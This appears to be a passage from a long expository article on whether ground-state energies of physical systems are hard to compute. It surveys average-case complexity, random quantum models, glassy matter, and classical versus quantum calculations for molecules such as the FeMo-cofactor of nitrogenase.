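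The classic example is the permanent, which adds up products of a matrix's entries like a determinant but without minus signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Computing the permanent is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Richard Lipton noticed that a program that works on most matrices can be made to work on all of them. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a random matrix R has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), then the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R are 20, 32 and 46. The permanent of A + tR is a quadratic in t, so these three values determine it as t² + 9t + 10, and setting t = 0 gives the permanent of A, which is 10. In the full argument the arithmetic is modulo a prime number. Each matrix A + tR with nonzero t is then completely random on its own, so a program that works on most matrices probably gets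 all the values right.

*Noise and the frontier of quantum supremacy* (2021) applies the same idea to random quantum circuits, and *Quantum advantage from random geometrically-two-local Hamiltonian dynamics* (2025) applies it to particles that evolve under random interactions between pairs. Both results are about computing the probability of one measurement outcome to within an exponentially small error, not about computing an energy.

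Lipton's method requires the answer to be a polynomial in the input, and a ground-state energy is not. Even the ground-state energy of the two-site Hubbard model contains a square root. In larger systems the energy can have kinks where a different state becomes the ground state.

A 2006 theorem by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan is another, more general obstacle. It shows that a reduction from the worst case of an NP-complete problem to the average case of a problem in NP can't make all its queries at once, unless a widely believed conjecture about classes above NP is false. *On Basing One-way Permutations on NP-hard Problems under Quantum Reductions* (2018) defines quantum versions of such reductions, which can make their queries in superposition.

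Random quantum systems are harder to analyze than random classical ones because the eigenstates of a random Hamiltonian are not known in advance, as *Average-case quantum complexity from glassiness* (Zlokapa, Kiani and Anschuetz, 2025) explains. In a random classical magnet, the possible states are always the same spin settings and only their energies are random, so one can average over the randomness for each setting separately. In a quantum system, the states also change from one random Hamiltonian to the next. Most existing quantum results concern tasks unlike the simulation of natural systems, according to *A rigorous quasipolynomial-time classical algorithm for SYK thermal expectations* (Zlokapa, 2026). There appears to be no proof that finding ground-state energies is QMA-hard on average for any natural distribution.

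### Random Hamiltonians that a quantum computer can handle

*Sparse random Hamiltonians are quantumly easy* (Chen, Dalzell and colleagues, 2023) proves that a quantum computer can efficiently prepare low-energy states for one kind of random Hamiltonian, a sum of m random terms on n qubits. Each term is a product of I, X, Y or Z operators, one per qubit, with a random sign. If m is about n⁵/ε⁴, then for nearly every draw the energy of the prepared state is within a fraction ε of the lowest.

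In this method, the computer sets each qubit to 0 or 1 at random, measures the energy and repeats this until the result is low enough. It works because a large share of all states have low energy. With suitable scaling, the energies lie between −2 and 2 and their density follows a semicircle. About 1.9% of the states are then within 10% of the lowest energy, and about one in 1,700 is within 1%, however many qubits there are. By contrast, for 100 independent spins that each have energy −1 or +1, only a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the states is within 10% of the lowest energy, so random guessing would fail.

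Most of the proof shows that the energies follow the semicircle distribution. Chen and colleagues start from a completely random matrix, for which this is a standard result, and replace its parts one at a time with the random products. Each replacement barely changes the distribution of energies, because the first three moments of the two kinds of part match.

The low-energy states are still complicated, since any circuit that prepares a state with a fixed fraction of the lowest energy needs at least about √m gates. This suggests that the states are hard to describe on a classical computer, although Chen and colleagues do not prove it. The lowest energy is easy to estimate, because it is close to −2 in almost every draw. Any classical difficulty in computing it must therefore lie in the small differences between draws.

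These systems do not resemble molecules. A typical term acts on 75 of 100 qubits, whereas electrons repel one another in pairs. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, n⁵/ε⁴ is 10¹⁸ terms, compared with at most about 10⁸ integrals for electrons in 100 orbitals. Chen and colleagues also warn that the argument does not apply to systems with few-particle interactions, because these have very few states near the bottom of the energy range.

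### Random interacting fermions

The Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev (SYK) model is the standard random model of strongly interacting fermions, which are particles, such as electrons, that obey the Pauli exclusion principle. Physicists use it to study unusual metals and black holes. It is built from Majorana operators, two for each state that an electron can occupy. Every set of four operators interacts with an independent random strength, so 100 operators have 3,921,225 interactions.

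Matthew Hastings and Ryan O'Donnell found a quantum algorithm that reaches a fixed fraction of the model's lowest energy. They also proved that no Gaussian state, and therefore no Slater determinant, can do so.

Anschuetz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strongly interacting fermions are non-trivial yet non-glassy*, trace the difference between random fermions and random spins to how strongly the terms of the Hamiltonian conflict. A spin that points along Z has no definite direction along X or Y, so the squares of its three average values add up to at most 1, and their mean is at most 1/3. For products on k qubits, the mean square is at most 3^(−k), whatever the size of the system. For products of four Majorana operators chosen from n, the maximum mean square falls as 1/n². A fermionic state chosen without looking at the random strengths is therefore extremely unlikely to have low energy.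 Since short circuits can produce only a limited number of states, a circuit needs at least about n³ gates to reach a fixed fraction of the lowest energy, and a neural network needs about n³ parameters to represent such a state.

These bounds are polynomial, so they do not rule out an efficient quantum algorithm. Anschuetz and colleagues also proved that the model has no glass transition in the sense that physicists usually test for. They suggest that a quantum computer can prepare its low-temperature states efficiently, but they have not proved it.

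The SYK model became a candidate for quantum advantage because it also has a sign problem and a lot of entanglement. However, *SYK thermal expectations are classically easy at any temperature* (Zlokapa and Kiani, 2026) showed that an ordinary computer can calculate many of the quantities one would measure. A system in equilibrium at temperature T is in its thermal state, in which each level of energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/k_BT). The algorithm starts at infinite temperature, where all levels are equally likely, and extrapolates to lower temperatures to predict averages of few-particle quantities. The extrapolation works as long as there is no phase transition on the way. The number of steps grows as n^O(log(n/ε)) for n particles and an error ε. If the constant in the exponent is 1, this means about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps for 100 particles and an error of 1%.

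Zlokapa and Kiani studied the SYK model with physicists' methods that are not fully rigorous. Zlokapa then proved their result for high enough temperatures, and Schmidhuber and Zlokapa (2026), in *Polynomial-time classical algorithms for mean-field models up to the glass transition*, proved that a classical algorithm takes only polynomial time at any fixed temperature. They calculate how the rest of a very large system acts on a single fermion on average, then correct for the particular random interaction strengths. In a test with 26 Majorana operators, they compared predictions for 1,500 averages with exact results, and the error shrank as they included more corrections. The exponent of the running time depends on the temperature, so the theorem does not cover the ground state.

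The sign problem, high entanglement and the failure of Gaussian states each cause particular methods to break down. The SYK results show that thermal averages can be easy to calculate even in a system with all three. This weakens arguments that a molecule must be hard for ordinary computers because it has one of these features.

The SYK model also represents molecules poorly. All its particles interact with one another at random strengths, and it has no nuclei, distances or kinetic energy. In a molecule, interactions weaken with distance, and a single determinant gives nearly all of the total energy.

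### Random spins and glassy states

Systems of spins with random interactions can be glassy, meaning that the thermal state splits into separate clusters with different patterns of spins, and moving between clusters requires changing a fixed fraction of all the spins. Zlokapa and colleagues find that qubits with random three-qubit interactions become glassy below a certain temperature. They call a quantum algorithm stable if its output changes gradually with the temperature setting. The thermal state changes abruptly at the glass transition, so a stable algorithm cannot reproduce the change. Simulated cooling for a fixed time and some short variational circuits are stable, but other algorithms may not be limited in this way.

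The paper is a preliminary draft, and the evidence that the system is glassy comes from the replica trick, a calculation that physicists rely on but cannot fully justify. The same calculation suggests that the glassy phase disappears when each interaction involves more qubits, with the threshold probably between four and eight.

| Random system | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Products acting on most of the qubits | A quantum computer can prepare low-energy states | Proof |
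| SYK fermions | An ordinary computer can calculate thermal averages at any fixed temperature | Proof |
| Qubits, three per interaction | Stable quantum algorithms fail at low temperature | Proof that assumes a non-rigorous calculation |
| Classical spins, three or more per interaction | An ordinary computer can calculate thermal averages down to the glass phase transition | Proof |

### Matter that never reaches its ground state

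As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any piece of matter as it cools. If QMA is also larger than BQP, some systems would never reach their ground states, however carefully one cooled them. A laboratory would find them only in a thermal state or a metastable one, which lasts a long time but is not the lowest in energy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Local minima in quantum systems* that the ground state is physically irrelevant in such cases, since no experiment ever observes it.

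In a spin glass such as copper with about 1% manganese, the interaction between two manganese atoms favours equal or opposite spins depending on the distance between them, and no arrangement of the spins can satisfy every pair. Below about 10 kelvin the spins freeze in a disordered pattern, and the magnetisation keeps drifting for hours or days. This fits Barahona's proof that finding the lowest energy of a three-dimensional spin glass is NP-hard, but the proof concerns the worst case, whereas a real alloy is a random instance. The spins would freeze even if P equalled NP, because they change a few at a time rather than following the best possible algorithm.

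Ordinary glasses show that matter can fail to reach its ground state even when that state is easy to find. The stable form of silica at room temperature is quartz, a crystal with nine atoms in its repeating unit, and crystallographers have known its structure since the 1920s. Molten silica usually cools to a glass instead, because its atoms must break strong bonds to rearrange and the liquid stiffens before they can. Diamond likewise has a free energy about 0.7 kcal/mol above that of graphite at room temperature, yet it does not turn into graphite on any human timescale.

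When random classical spins interact three or more at a time, cooling gets stuck at a higher temperature than that of the thermal state's phase transition. Schmidhuber and Zlokapa show that between these two temperatures, an ordinary computer can calculate the equilibrium averages in polynomial time, even though a cooled sample would not reach equilibrium.

### Soap films and proteins

*NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (Scott Aaronson, 2005) examines the argument, sometimes made, that nature solves NP-hard problems and computers should therefore be able to do so too. One of its examples is a soap film between two glass plates joined by pegs. The film shrinks as far as it can, and finding the shortest network that connects a set of points is NP-hard. When Aaronson tried the experiment with four or five pegs, the film often formed the shortest network, but with more pegs it tended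 to get stuck in a longer one. Some films contained closed loops, which the shortest network never does.

A film can get stuck with only four pegs. If the pegs stand at the corners of a 1 by 1.2 rectangle, there are two networks, of lengths 2.93 and 3.08, in which the films meet at 120° and all forces balance. A film in the longer network stays there because every small movement would lengthen it.

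Proteins are Aaronson's other example. A chain of 100 amino acids with three possible arrangements at each link has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, yet many proteins fold within seconds, even though finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models. He argues that evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, and that some still get stuck in the wrong shape, as prions do. A chain designed to encode a hard puzzle would probably not fold to its lowest-energy shape.

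### Cooling as a quantum computation

Even when a material cools easily to its ground state, an ordinary computer may be unable to predict the result. Chen, Huang and colleagues made this precise by studying local minima, states whose energy no small disturbance can lower.

The definition of a local minimum depends on which disturbances one allows. If they are short steps in the evolution of an isolated quantum system, almost every random state of many qubits is approximately a local minimum, so finding one is trivial and gives no information about the material. Chen and colleagues therefore use brief contact with a cold heat bath, which can carry energy away irreversibly. They prove that a quantum computer can always find a local minimum of this kind in polynomial time by repeatedly choosing contacts that lower the energy.

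They then construct two-dimensional systems similar to Kitaev's, whose ground states encode quantum computations that need no witness. In these systems every approximate local minimum is close to the ground state, so cooling always succeeds. An ordinary computer that could efficiently predict the outcome could also efficiently simulate any quantum computer, which is impossible unless BQP equals BPP, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of random choices.

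When the circuit takes a witness, each possible witness has its own history state, and most of these states are local minima in which the circuit rejects the witness. There are about a million possible 20-bit witnesses, and the circuit may accept only one. Chen and colleagues expect such a system, when cooled, to stay stuck in a local minimum for a long time.

The theorem refutes the idea that whatever nature does easily must be easy for ordinary computers, but its systems are artificial, and it requires a temperature that falls as the encoded computation gets longer. Whether a fixed temperature would be enough is an open question. Chen and colleagues suggest that many real materials have no bad local minima, because they reach their ground states when cooled, but nobody has proved this for a broad class of materials.

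### Algorithms for thermal states

Several groups have recently designed quantum algorithms that bring a simulated system to its thermal state by imitating a heat bath. Their running time depends mostly on the mixing time, which is how long the system takes to get close to the thermal state from any starting state. Cambyse Rouzé, Daniel Stilck França and Álvaro Alhambra proved that the mixing time is short at high temperatures, and that calculating thermal averages is BQP-complete if the temperature may fall as the system grows. Zlokapa writes that it is still unknown whether quantum computers have an advantage at a fixed temperature.

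Štěpán Šmíd, Richard Meister, Mario Berta and Roberto Bondesan proved in 2025 that a quantum computer can prepare the thermal state of the Hubbard model at any fixed temperature in about n³ steps for n sites. Their proof requires the repulsion U to be small compared with the hopping t, so it does not cover the copper-oxide superconductors, where U is much larger than t.

Zlokapa and Kiani suggest that ordinary computers may do as well as quantum ones in many of the cases that are easy for quantum computers. They prove that their extrapolation gives the free energy of any system with few-particle interactions if the temperature is high enough. For spins on a square grid with interactions between neighbours, the proof covers temperatures above about 38 times the interaction strength. For an interaction of 0.1 electronvolts, typical of copper oxides, this limit is above 40,000 kelvin. They expect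 the method to work at any temperature above a phase transition, and their numerical examples, which include the Hubbard model with electrons added or removed, support this. If they are right, quantum computers will have a large advantage for thermal averages mainly below phase transitions, where cooling also tends to slow down.

### The states a designer needs

The argument from nature has different consequences for electrons and nuclei. At room temperature, k_BT is about 0.026 electronvolts. If a molecule's first excited electronic state is 5 electronvolts above its ground state, the molecule is about 10⁻⁸⁵ times as likely to be in that excited state as in the ground state. For fixed nuclei, the electronic ground state is therefore the one that experiments observe in most stable molecules, and the one a chemist needs.

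In the hard instances from Schuch and Verstraete's proof, the spin states are so close in energy that all arrangements of the spins are almost equally likely at room temperature. A hundred such spins contribute −100 k_BT ln 2, or about −41 kcal/mol, to the free energy. A chemist can calculate this contribution without knowing which arrangement has the lowest energy. Some magnetic molecules, however, have spin states separated by about k_BT, and a chemist designing such molecules needs the energies of several states and their probabilities.

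The nuclei, by contrast, often stay in an arrangement that does not have the lowest energy. How long that arrangement lasts depends on the temperature and the energy barriers around it. The table uses the Eyring equation for a single escape path, with the transmission coefficient κ = 1.

| Barrier (kcal/mol) | Average wait at 298 K | Average wait at 600 K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 microseconds | 0.4 nanoseconds |
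| 20 | 74 seconds | 1.5 microseconds |
| 30 | 50 years | 7 milliseconds |
| 40 | 1 billion years | 30 seconds |

A coating whose structure is protected by an energy barrier of 30 kcal/mol could last for decades at room temperature but fail immediately in an engine. Its designer needs the energies of the arrangements that the nuclei reach during manufacture and use, and the barriers between them. The lowest-energy arrangement matters only if the material can reach it in that time.

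A material can sometimes reach a lower-energy state unexpectedly. In 1998 a new crystal form of the HIV drug ritonavir appeared during manufacture. It was more stable than the known form and much less soluble, so the capsules no longer dissolved properly, and Abbott had to withdraw them and reformulate the drug. A calculation of the lowest-energy crystal could have shown that another form existed, but predicting when it would appear would have required knowing how fast its first crystals form.

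## Calculations on real molecules and model materials

The hardness theorems don't establish how much computation a particular molecule takes, so researchers can only find out by doing the calculations. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses such calculations to test the common belief that the time needed to find a typical molecule's ground-state energy grows exponentially with the molecule's size on an ordinary computer but only polynomially on a quantum one. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023, and its 18 authors include Chan and researchers from the quantum-computing groups at Google and Amazon.

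Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove or disprove this belief, because "typical" has no exact definition. They looked instead for evidence on whether classical methods need exponential time on the problems chemists care about, and whether a quantum computer can easily prepare a starting state close to the ground state. Without such a state, the computer has to repeat the energy measurement many times.

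### Ordinary molecules

Chemists usually use coupled cluster theory to calculate accurate energies. It starts from a determinant and corrects it by moving electrons into empty orbitals, up to two at a time in CCSD, three in CCSDT and four in CCSDTQ. The larger versions require more computation. The method automatically includes combinations of independent moves in different parts of a molecule, so the number of unknowns grows only polynomially with the molecule's size. The standard version, CCSD(T), estimates the effect of the three-electron moves instead of solving for them.

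Distant electrons barely affect one another, and local versions of the method use this to reduce computation. Lee and colleagues applied one to hydrocarbon chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, and the computing time grew almost in proportion to the length. For chains of 2 to 20 carbons, the error per carbon atom relative to measured heats of formation stayed constant. They also cite a calculation on a fragment of photosystem II, the plant protein that splits water, that treated thousands of electrons on a few processor cores.

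Errors per atom add up, so the error per atom has to shrink as the molecule grows to keep the total at 1 kcal/mol. If the computation required rises exponentially as the error per atom shrinks, the computation needed for a fixed total error grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, even though each individual calculation seemed to need little.

Lee and colleagues tested how computing time grows with accuracy on a nitrogen molecule. As they allowed more electrons to move at once, the time rose only as a power of one over the error. Calculating a gas of separate nitrogen molecules to a fixed total error would therefore take polynomial time. They conjecture that the same growth rate holds for other ordinary molecules, but their evidence for this rate is a single two-atom molecule.

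A blind comparison on benzene shows how hard it is to calculate a total energy almost exactly. In 2020 Janus Eriksen and colleagues asked several groups to calculate benzene's correlation energy in the same small basis, each with its own near-exact method. The problem has 30 electrons in 108 orbitals, which gives about 8 × 10³⁵ determinants. Most results were close to −863 millihartree, but they ranged from −860.0 to −864.2, a spread of 2.6 kcal/mol. The organisers called the typical deviation of 1.3 millihartree considerable, because every method had done very well on smaller molecules.

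Later that year Loos, Damour and Anthony Scemama obtained −863.4 with a method that selects the most important determinants, and in 2021 their group extended the approach to twelve ring-shaped molecules. The exact value for benzene in this basis is unknown. For most chemical purposes this does not matter, because the energy error from using such a small basis is far larger than the differences between the methods. Benzene's electrons are all paired, and chemists calculate its reactions routinely.

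### Magnets and the Hubbard model

Solids with strongly interacting electrons are harder to treat in full detail, so researchers often test their methods on the Heisenberg and Hubbard models. To compare results when nobody knows the exact energy, Dian Wu, Giuseppe Carleo and colleagues introduced the V-score in *Science* in 2024:

V = N × Var(H) / (E − E∞)²

Here N is the number of particles, E is the energy of the approximate state, and E∞ is the energy of a reference state without correlations. Var(H) is the variance of the energy, which is zero for the exact ground state because that state has a definite energy.

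For two spins with the Heisenberg interaction, the ground state is the singlet, which has energy −3 and a V-score of 0. A state that is 99% singlet and 1% triplet has energy −2.96 and a score of 0.036. At 90% singlet the score is 0.43, and the state with one spin up and one down, which is half singlet, scores 8. A triplet has energy +1 but also scores 0, because it too has a definite energy. A low score therefore shows that a state is close to some state of definite energy, which may not be the ground state.

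Wu and colleagues collected energies and variances from many methods and ranked systems by difficulty using the best score for each. Chains and magnets without competing interactions were the easiest. The hardest included Heisenberg spins on the pyrochlore lattice, which is made of corner-sharing tetrahedra, and the Hubbard model with some electrons added or removed. They recommend the hard cases as targets for new classical methods and for quantum computers.

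Lee and colleagues used tensor networks, the family of methods that includes projected entangled pair states, to study an easy system and a hard one. For the easy one, Heisenberg spins on a cube, they increased the size from 27 sites to 1,000. The computing time grew almost in proportion to the number of sites, and the relative error stayed nearly constant. The hard one was the Hubbard model with one electron in eight removed, on strips of 4 × 4, 8 × 4 and 16 × 4 sites. The error fell as a power of the bond dimension and depended little on the length of the strip.

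The cubic magnet has no sign problem, so it's one of the easier three-dimensional systems. The Hubbard strips grow only in length, so they are more like a chain than a sheet. In three dimensions, Lee and colleagues could not run calculations with bond dimensions large enough to measure how the amount of computation depends on the error.

In a 2026 post on the Quantum Frontiers blog, *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing*, Chan cites two larger calculations from 2025 as evidence that the two-dimensional Hubbard model does not become exponentially harder on larger lattices. It remains difficult to choose between several candidate ground states whose energies are almost the same. In his 2024 lecture, Chan argued that all the candidates have short classical descriptions, and that a tenfold improvement in accuracy would probably settle most of the open questions about which has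 the lowest energy.

### Iron–sulfur clusters

The molecule that quantum-computing researchers have cited most often is the FeMo-cofactor, the active site of nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. It contains seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulfurs and a carbon. Each iron atom has four or five unpaired electrons, and the electrons on neighbouring atoms interact.

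Lee and colleagues calculated ground states for related clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms. They included only the orbitals most involved in the interactions, known as the active space, which had up to 20, 36 and 77 orbitals respectively. They looked for the single determinant with the largest squared overlap with the ground state, since a quantum computer would probably start from a determinant. The overlap fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, as it does for collections of independent units. For the FeMo-cofactor it was about 10⁻⁷, so a quantum computer would have to repeat the measurement about ten million times. Combining determinants into states of definite total spin raised the overlap, but it still fell exponentially.

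Lee and colleagues also tried preparing the ground state of a 12-orbital, 24-qubit model of the two-iron cluster by slowly changing a simpler Hamiltonian into the model's. They tested more than 100 starting Hamiltonians without interactions and others with some of the interactions. The estimated preparation time varied by eight orders of magnitude. Preparing the ground state from the lowest-energy determinant, the obvious starting point, took longer than measuring the energy. Among the interacting Hamiltonians, preparation became faster than measurement only if the starting one already included the interactions among 20 of the 24 qubits, which would mean solving most of the problem classically first.

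They also improved the starting state for the two-iron cluster step by step with the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG). The computation required grew only as a power of the inverse of the missing overlap, and the energy error shrank as a power of the missing overlap. If a large cluster behaves roughly like several small ones joined together, a classical computer that can prepare a good enough starting state can also calculate the energy. A quantum computer may then still be faster, but not exponentially.

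The clusters also gave some evidence of how much classical computation they require. The bond dimension needed for an error of one millihartree per metal atom was similar for the four-iron clusters and for two forms of an eight-iron cluster in the same enzyme. *Chemically decisive benchmarks on the path to quantum utility* (2026) describes the two-iron cluster as within reach of DMRG despite its strong correlation, and uses it to test quantum algorithms for that reason.

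Three sizes are too few to tell polynomial from exponential growth. If a method's runtime grows as the seventh power of the number of orbitals, it increases about 11,000-fold from 20 to 76 orbitals. An exponential runtime that doubles every 4.15 orbitals increases by the same factor. At 36 orbitals the two curves differ by a factor of only about four, and runtimes for two clusters of the same size can easily differ by more than that. At 200 orbitals the curves would differ by a factor of about a million.

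Lee and colleagues concluded that evidence for an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found". They did not rule out such an advantage for specific molecules, and they noted that a polynomial speedup could be very useful. Their paper covers only ground-state energies, not how electrons move over time.

### A classical answer for the FeMo-cofactor

Reiher and colleagues proposed the FeMo-cofactor as a target for quantum computers and described it with a model of 54 orbitals, or 108 qubits. Chan recalls in Quantum Frontiers that his group solved this model in a few hours on a laptop. The model's ground state had none of the unpaired electrons that make the real cofactor difficult. In 2019 his group published a replacement with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which became the standard test for estimating the resources a quantum computer would need.

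*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reported the ground-state energy of the larger model. Earlier DMRG calculations had given energies about 63 kcal/mol too high. The new calculation was possible because the group realised that the cofactor has many competing states, each fairly simple, so most of the work is finding the right one.

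The list of candidates comes from the chemistry of iron. Three of the seven iron atoms have spins that point opposite to the other four, which gives 35 patterns. Three iron atoms each carry an extra electron. The model allows 18 ways to place these electrons among the atoms, and each can occupy any of five orbitals, for a total of 35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 candidates.

1. They ran a Hartree–Fock calculation from each of the 78,750 starting points and kept the 24 best for each spin pattern, or 840 in all.
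2. They ranked these with CCSD and kept 12 to 24 for each pattern.
3. They ranked the remaining candidates with CCSDT and DMRG.
4. They ran the most expensive calculations on only three states.

They also let spin-up and spin-down electrons occupy different orbitals. Unlike the true ground state, a state built this way does not have a definite total spin. This raises the energy only slightly, because states that differ only in total spin are expected to lie within 1 kcal/mol of one another. The state also contains much less entanglement, so DMRG needs a smaller bond dimension.

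DMRG is limited by entanglement, and coupled cluster theory by how far the true state is from the starting determinant. Zhai and colleagues extrapolated both sets of results to the exact limit and obtained −22,140.4101 and −22,140.4111 hartree, which differ by 0.6 kcal/mol. Because such extrapolations have no theoretical guarantee, they also gave a more cautious error estimate of ±1.25 kcal/mol. Their lowest DMRG energy before extrapolation was 8.76 kcal/mol above the final estimate.

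Two spin patterns, and possibly a third, have the same energy to within this error, so the calculation gives the ground-state energy but does not determine which pattern the ground state has.

Zhai and colleagues compared the amount of computation required with an estimate for a quantum computer. The times in the table assume that the supercomputer Frontier runs at its full measured speed, which real programs don't achieve.

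| Calculation | Processor core-hours | Ideal time on Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest CCSDTQ calculation | 40,000 | 1.9 seconds |
| All DMRG calculations used for the extrapolation | 2.8 million | 46 seconds |
| CCSDTQ in all 76 orbitals (estimated) | 0.9 million | 21 seconds |
| DMRG to 1 kcal/mol without extrapolation (estimated) | 4.1 billion | 22.9 hours |

The quantum estimate of 8.6 hours assumes a starting state with a large overlap. With Lee and colleagues' squared overlap of 10⁻⁷, the calculation would need ten million repetitions and take nearly 10,000 years. But the classical search with which Zhai and colleagues solved the problem also found a single determinant with an overlap of 0.4468, enough for a handful of attempts to succeed. The overlaps differ so much because Lee and colleagues compared determinants with a ground state of definite total spin, while Zhai and colleagues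 allowed the spin symmetry to break. They interpret their figure as the overlap with all the states within 1 kcal/mol of the ground state.

Chan sees the result as an example of the "classical heuristic cost conjecture" he set out in his lecture. The conjecture is that classical methods converge to the ground state without exponential effort if they start from a suitable simple state. Finding that state is NP-hard in general. For the FeMo-cofactor, a program could try every candidate on the list, but such lists grow quickly with cluster size. If doubling the size of the cluster squared the number of candidates, there would be about 6.2 billion.

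Chan replies that no known enzyme cofactor contains more transition metal atoms than this one. Materials can contain any number of these atoms, but he doubts that their ground states are as complicated as the number of arrangements suggests.

### Objections and replies

James Whitfield, a co-author of the hardness proof for electrons in a fixed basis, questioned how far the result extends. He told Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) that 20 years of effort can solve a single system without showing whether the solution transfers to others. He also said that researchers never expected quantum computers to have an advantage in calculating a single ground-state energy. He expects their advantage to come from simulating how a system changes over time. Chan's group has used similar strategies for clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms,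 which is some evidence of transfer, but all of these are iron–sulfur clusters.

Zhai and colleagues also treated only the resting state of nitrogenase, which comes before the first of the eight steps in the enzyme's usual proposed mechanism. Daniel Suess, a chemist at MIT who studies the enzyme, told Quanta Magazine that the field is far from a full description, though he found the method promising. Chan agrees that the total energy of a model is an artificial target and that chemists need the energy differences between steps.

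Alexeev, Batista and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Quantum Computing Applications in Quantum Chemistry*, still begin their case for quantum computers with the exponential growth of classical resource requirements. Leimkuhler and Whaley contend that no scalable classical method exists for strongly correlated molecules, by which they mean molecules with both static and dynamic correlation. In static correlation, several arrangements of the electrons matter about equally. In dynamic correlation, a huge number of arrangements each contribute a little, as electrons avoid one another.

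Leimkuhler and Whaley's objection applies to the dynamic correlation, much of which is missing from Zhai and colleagues' 76-orbital model of the interactions between the metal atoms. When Zhai and colleagues increased the number of orbitals to 404, they could run only the less demanding coupled cluster methods, and they estimated an uncertainty of about 5 kcal/mol in the order of the spin patterns. The same families of patterns remained lowest in energy, and the gap between the two lowest patterns was about 1.6 kcal/mol. The claim of chemical accuracy thus holds for the model but not for the cofactor in the enzyme.

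*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed and cost of quantum and classical calculations for seven demanding systems, including the FeMo-cofactor, other iron–sulfur clusters, the drug-metabolising enzyme cytochrome P450 and ruthenium catalysts. The classical calculations used two methods that select the most important determinants. In all seven cases, the quantum computer's running time was shorter than the classical calculation's total time summed over all processor cores. But even at an optimistic $7,000 per hour for the quantum computer, the classical calculation was cheaper for six of the seven.

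For the two-iron cluster, Koh and colleagues measured 23 core-days for the classical calculation and estimated that a quantum computer with millions of physical qubits would take about half an hour. The quantum calculation would cost about $3,400 at $7,000 per hour, compared with about $27 for the classical one at an assumed five cents per core-hour.

The FeMo-cofactor was the exception, because the answer depends on the classical method and the extrapolation used. After 595 core-days, Koh and colleagues' calculation still relied on an estimated correction of 32 kcal/mol for omitted determinants. Four of their seven calculations stopped before reaching chemical accuracy, so some of their other estimates are also projections.

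### Converged calculations with the wrong energy

Classical methods for these systems usually have no guaranteed error bound, so chemists judge a result by whether it has converged and whether other methods agree. Koh and colleagues found published energies that seemed converged but were wrong. For two models of cytochrome P450, their energies were 31.8 and 22.1 millihartree (20 and 14 kcal/mol) below published DMRG values. Their method never gives an energy below the true one, so the published values must have been too high.

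These models had 23 and 31 orbitals, sizes at which chemists expect DMRG to be accurate. Koh and colleagues reproduced the lower energies with their own DMRG calculations, but they also found that the program can settle on a higher-energy state and still meet strict convergence criteria. The mistake would also affect a quantum calculation, because starting states taken from the correct and incorrect solutions differed in their squared overlap with the best available ground state by more than ten orders of magnitude.

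Agreement with a trusted value can also be accidental. Kjønstad, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Can phaseless auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo with broken symmetry trials*, studied a Monte Carlo method whose walkers are determinants and which uses a trial state to control the sign problem. Better trial states usually give more accurate energies. But when Kjønstad and colleagues replaced a simple Hartree–Fock trial state with increasingly accurate ones for the two-iron and four-iron clusters and the FeMo-cofactor, the energy could become less accurate. It improved again only when the trial state was very close to the true ground state.

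They concluded that the simple trial state had given good energies because its errors happened to cancel. Comparing only the final energy with a reference would therefore have made the method seem reliable. In the two-iron cluster, the energy sometimes got worse even though both the trial state and the walkers had moved closer to the exact ground state. This is possible because the method's energy, unlike that of DMRG, may lie above or below the true value.

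The agreement between DMRG and coupled cluster theory for the FeMo-cofactor is better evidence, because the two methods fail for different reasons and Zhai and colleagues tested their extrapolation on a four-iron cluster. But both methods started from the same list of spin patterns and orbital occupations. If the true ground state were of a kind missing from that list, both methods could give the same wrong answer. Zhai and colleagues examined one such kind, in which the spins do not all lie along a single axis, using methods that require less computation.

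### Systems that remain hard

*Position* lists the cases in which CCSD(T) is unreliable: transition metals, breaking bonds, excited states and metals. Coupled cluster theory can still treat some transition metal systems, such as the FeMo-cofactor, if one finds the right starting determinant and includes enough simultaneous electron excitations. But doing this for one state of the cofactor, in a simplified model, took years of research and millions of core-hours. *Position* concedes that nobody knows whether real chemical problems are as hard as the general one.

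High-temperature superconductors are still a problem because their candidate ground states are so close in energy. Chan's lecture also describes problems that are hard because they require so many energies, even though each is easy to calculate. To predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, for example, a chemist must average over the motion of the protein and the surrounding water. This takes about 10⁸ energy calculations, so each must take about a millisecond for the program to finish in a day. Density functional theory is usually accurate enough for this but far too slow.

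Chemists have mostly published calculations on systems that existing methods could handle, and a molecule on which every method failed would be less likely to appear in print. Chan suggests that the locality on which classical methods rely comes partly from the laws of nature and partly from chemists' lack of precise quantum control over matter, which limits the systems they study. Existing chemistry is therefore weaker evidence about materials designed to be highly entangled.

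Leimkuhler and colleagues call a small fraction of stable molecules strongly correlated, but there is no agreed percentage, and any figure depends on which compounds one counts. PubChem, a public database of more than 100 million compounds, consists mostly of organic molecules whose electrons are all paired. The Cambridge Structural Database holds more than a million measured crystal structures, and more than half of them contain a metal. That proportion overstates how many are strongly correlated, because many metal compounds also have only paired electrons.

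A count of stable molecules also leaves out the structures that form during reactions. Coupled cluster theory works well for a nitrogen molecule at its normal bond length, but CCSD(T) fails badly when the triple bond is partly broken, because several arrangements of the electrons become equally important. Any catalyst that turns nitrogen into ammonia, including nitrogenase, has to break that bond.

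## Arguments about what a superintelligent designer could compute

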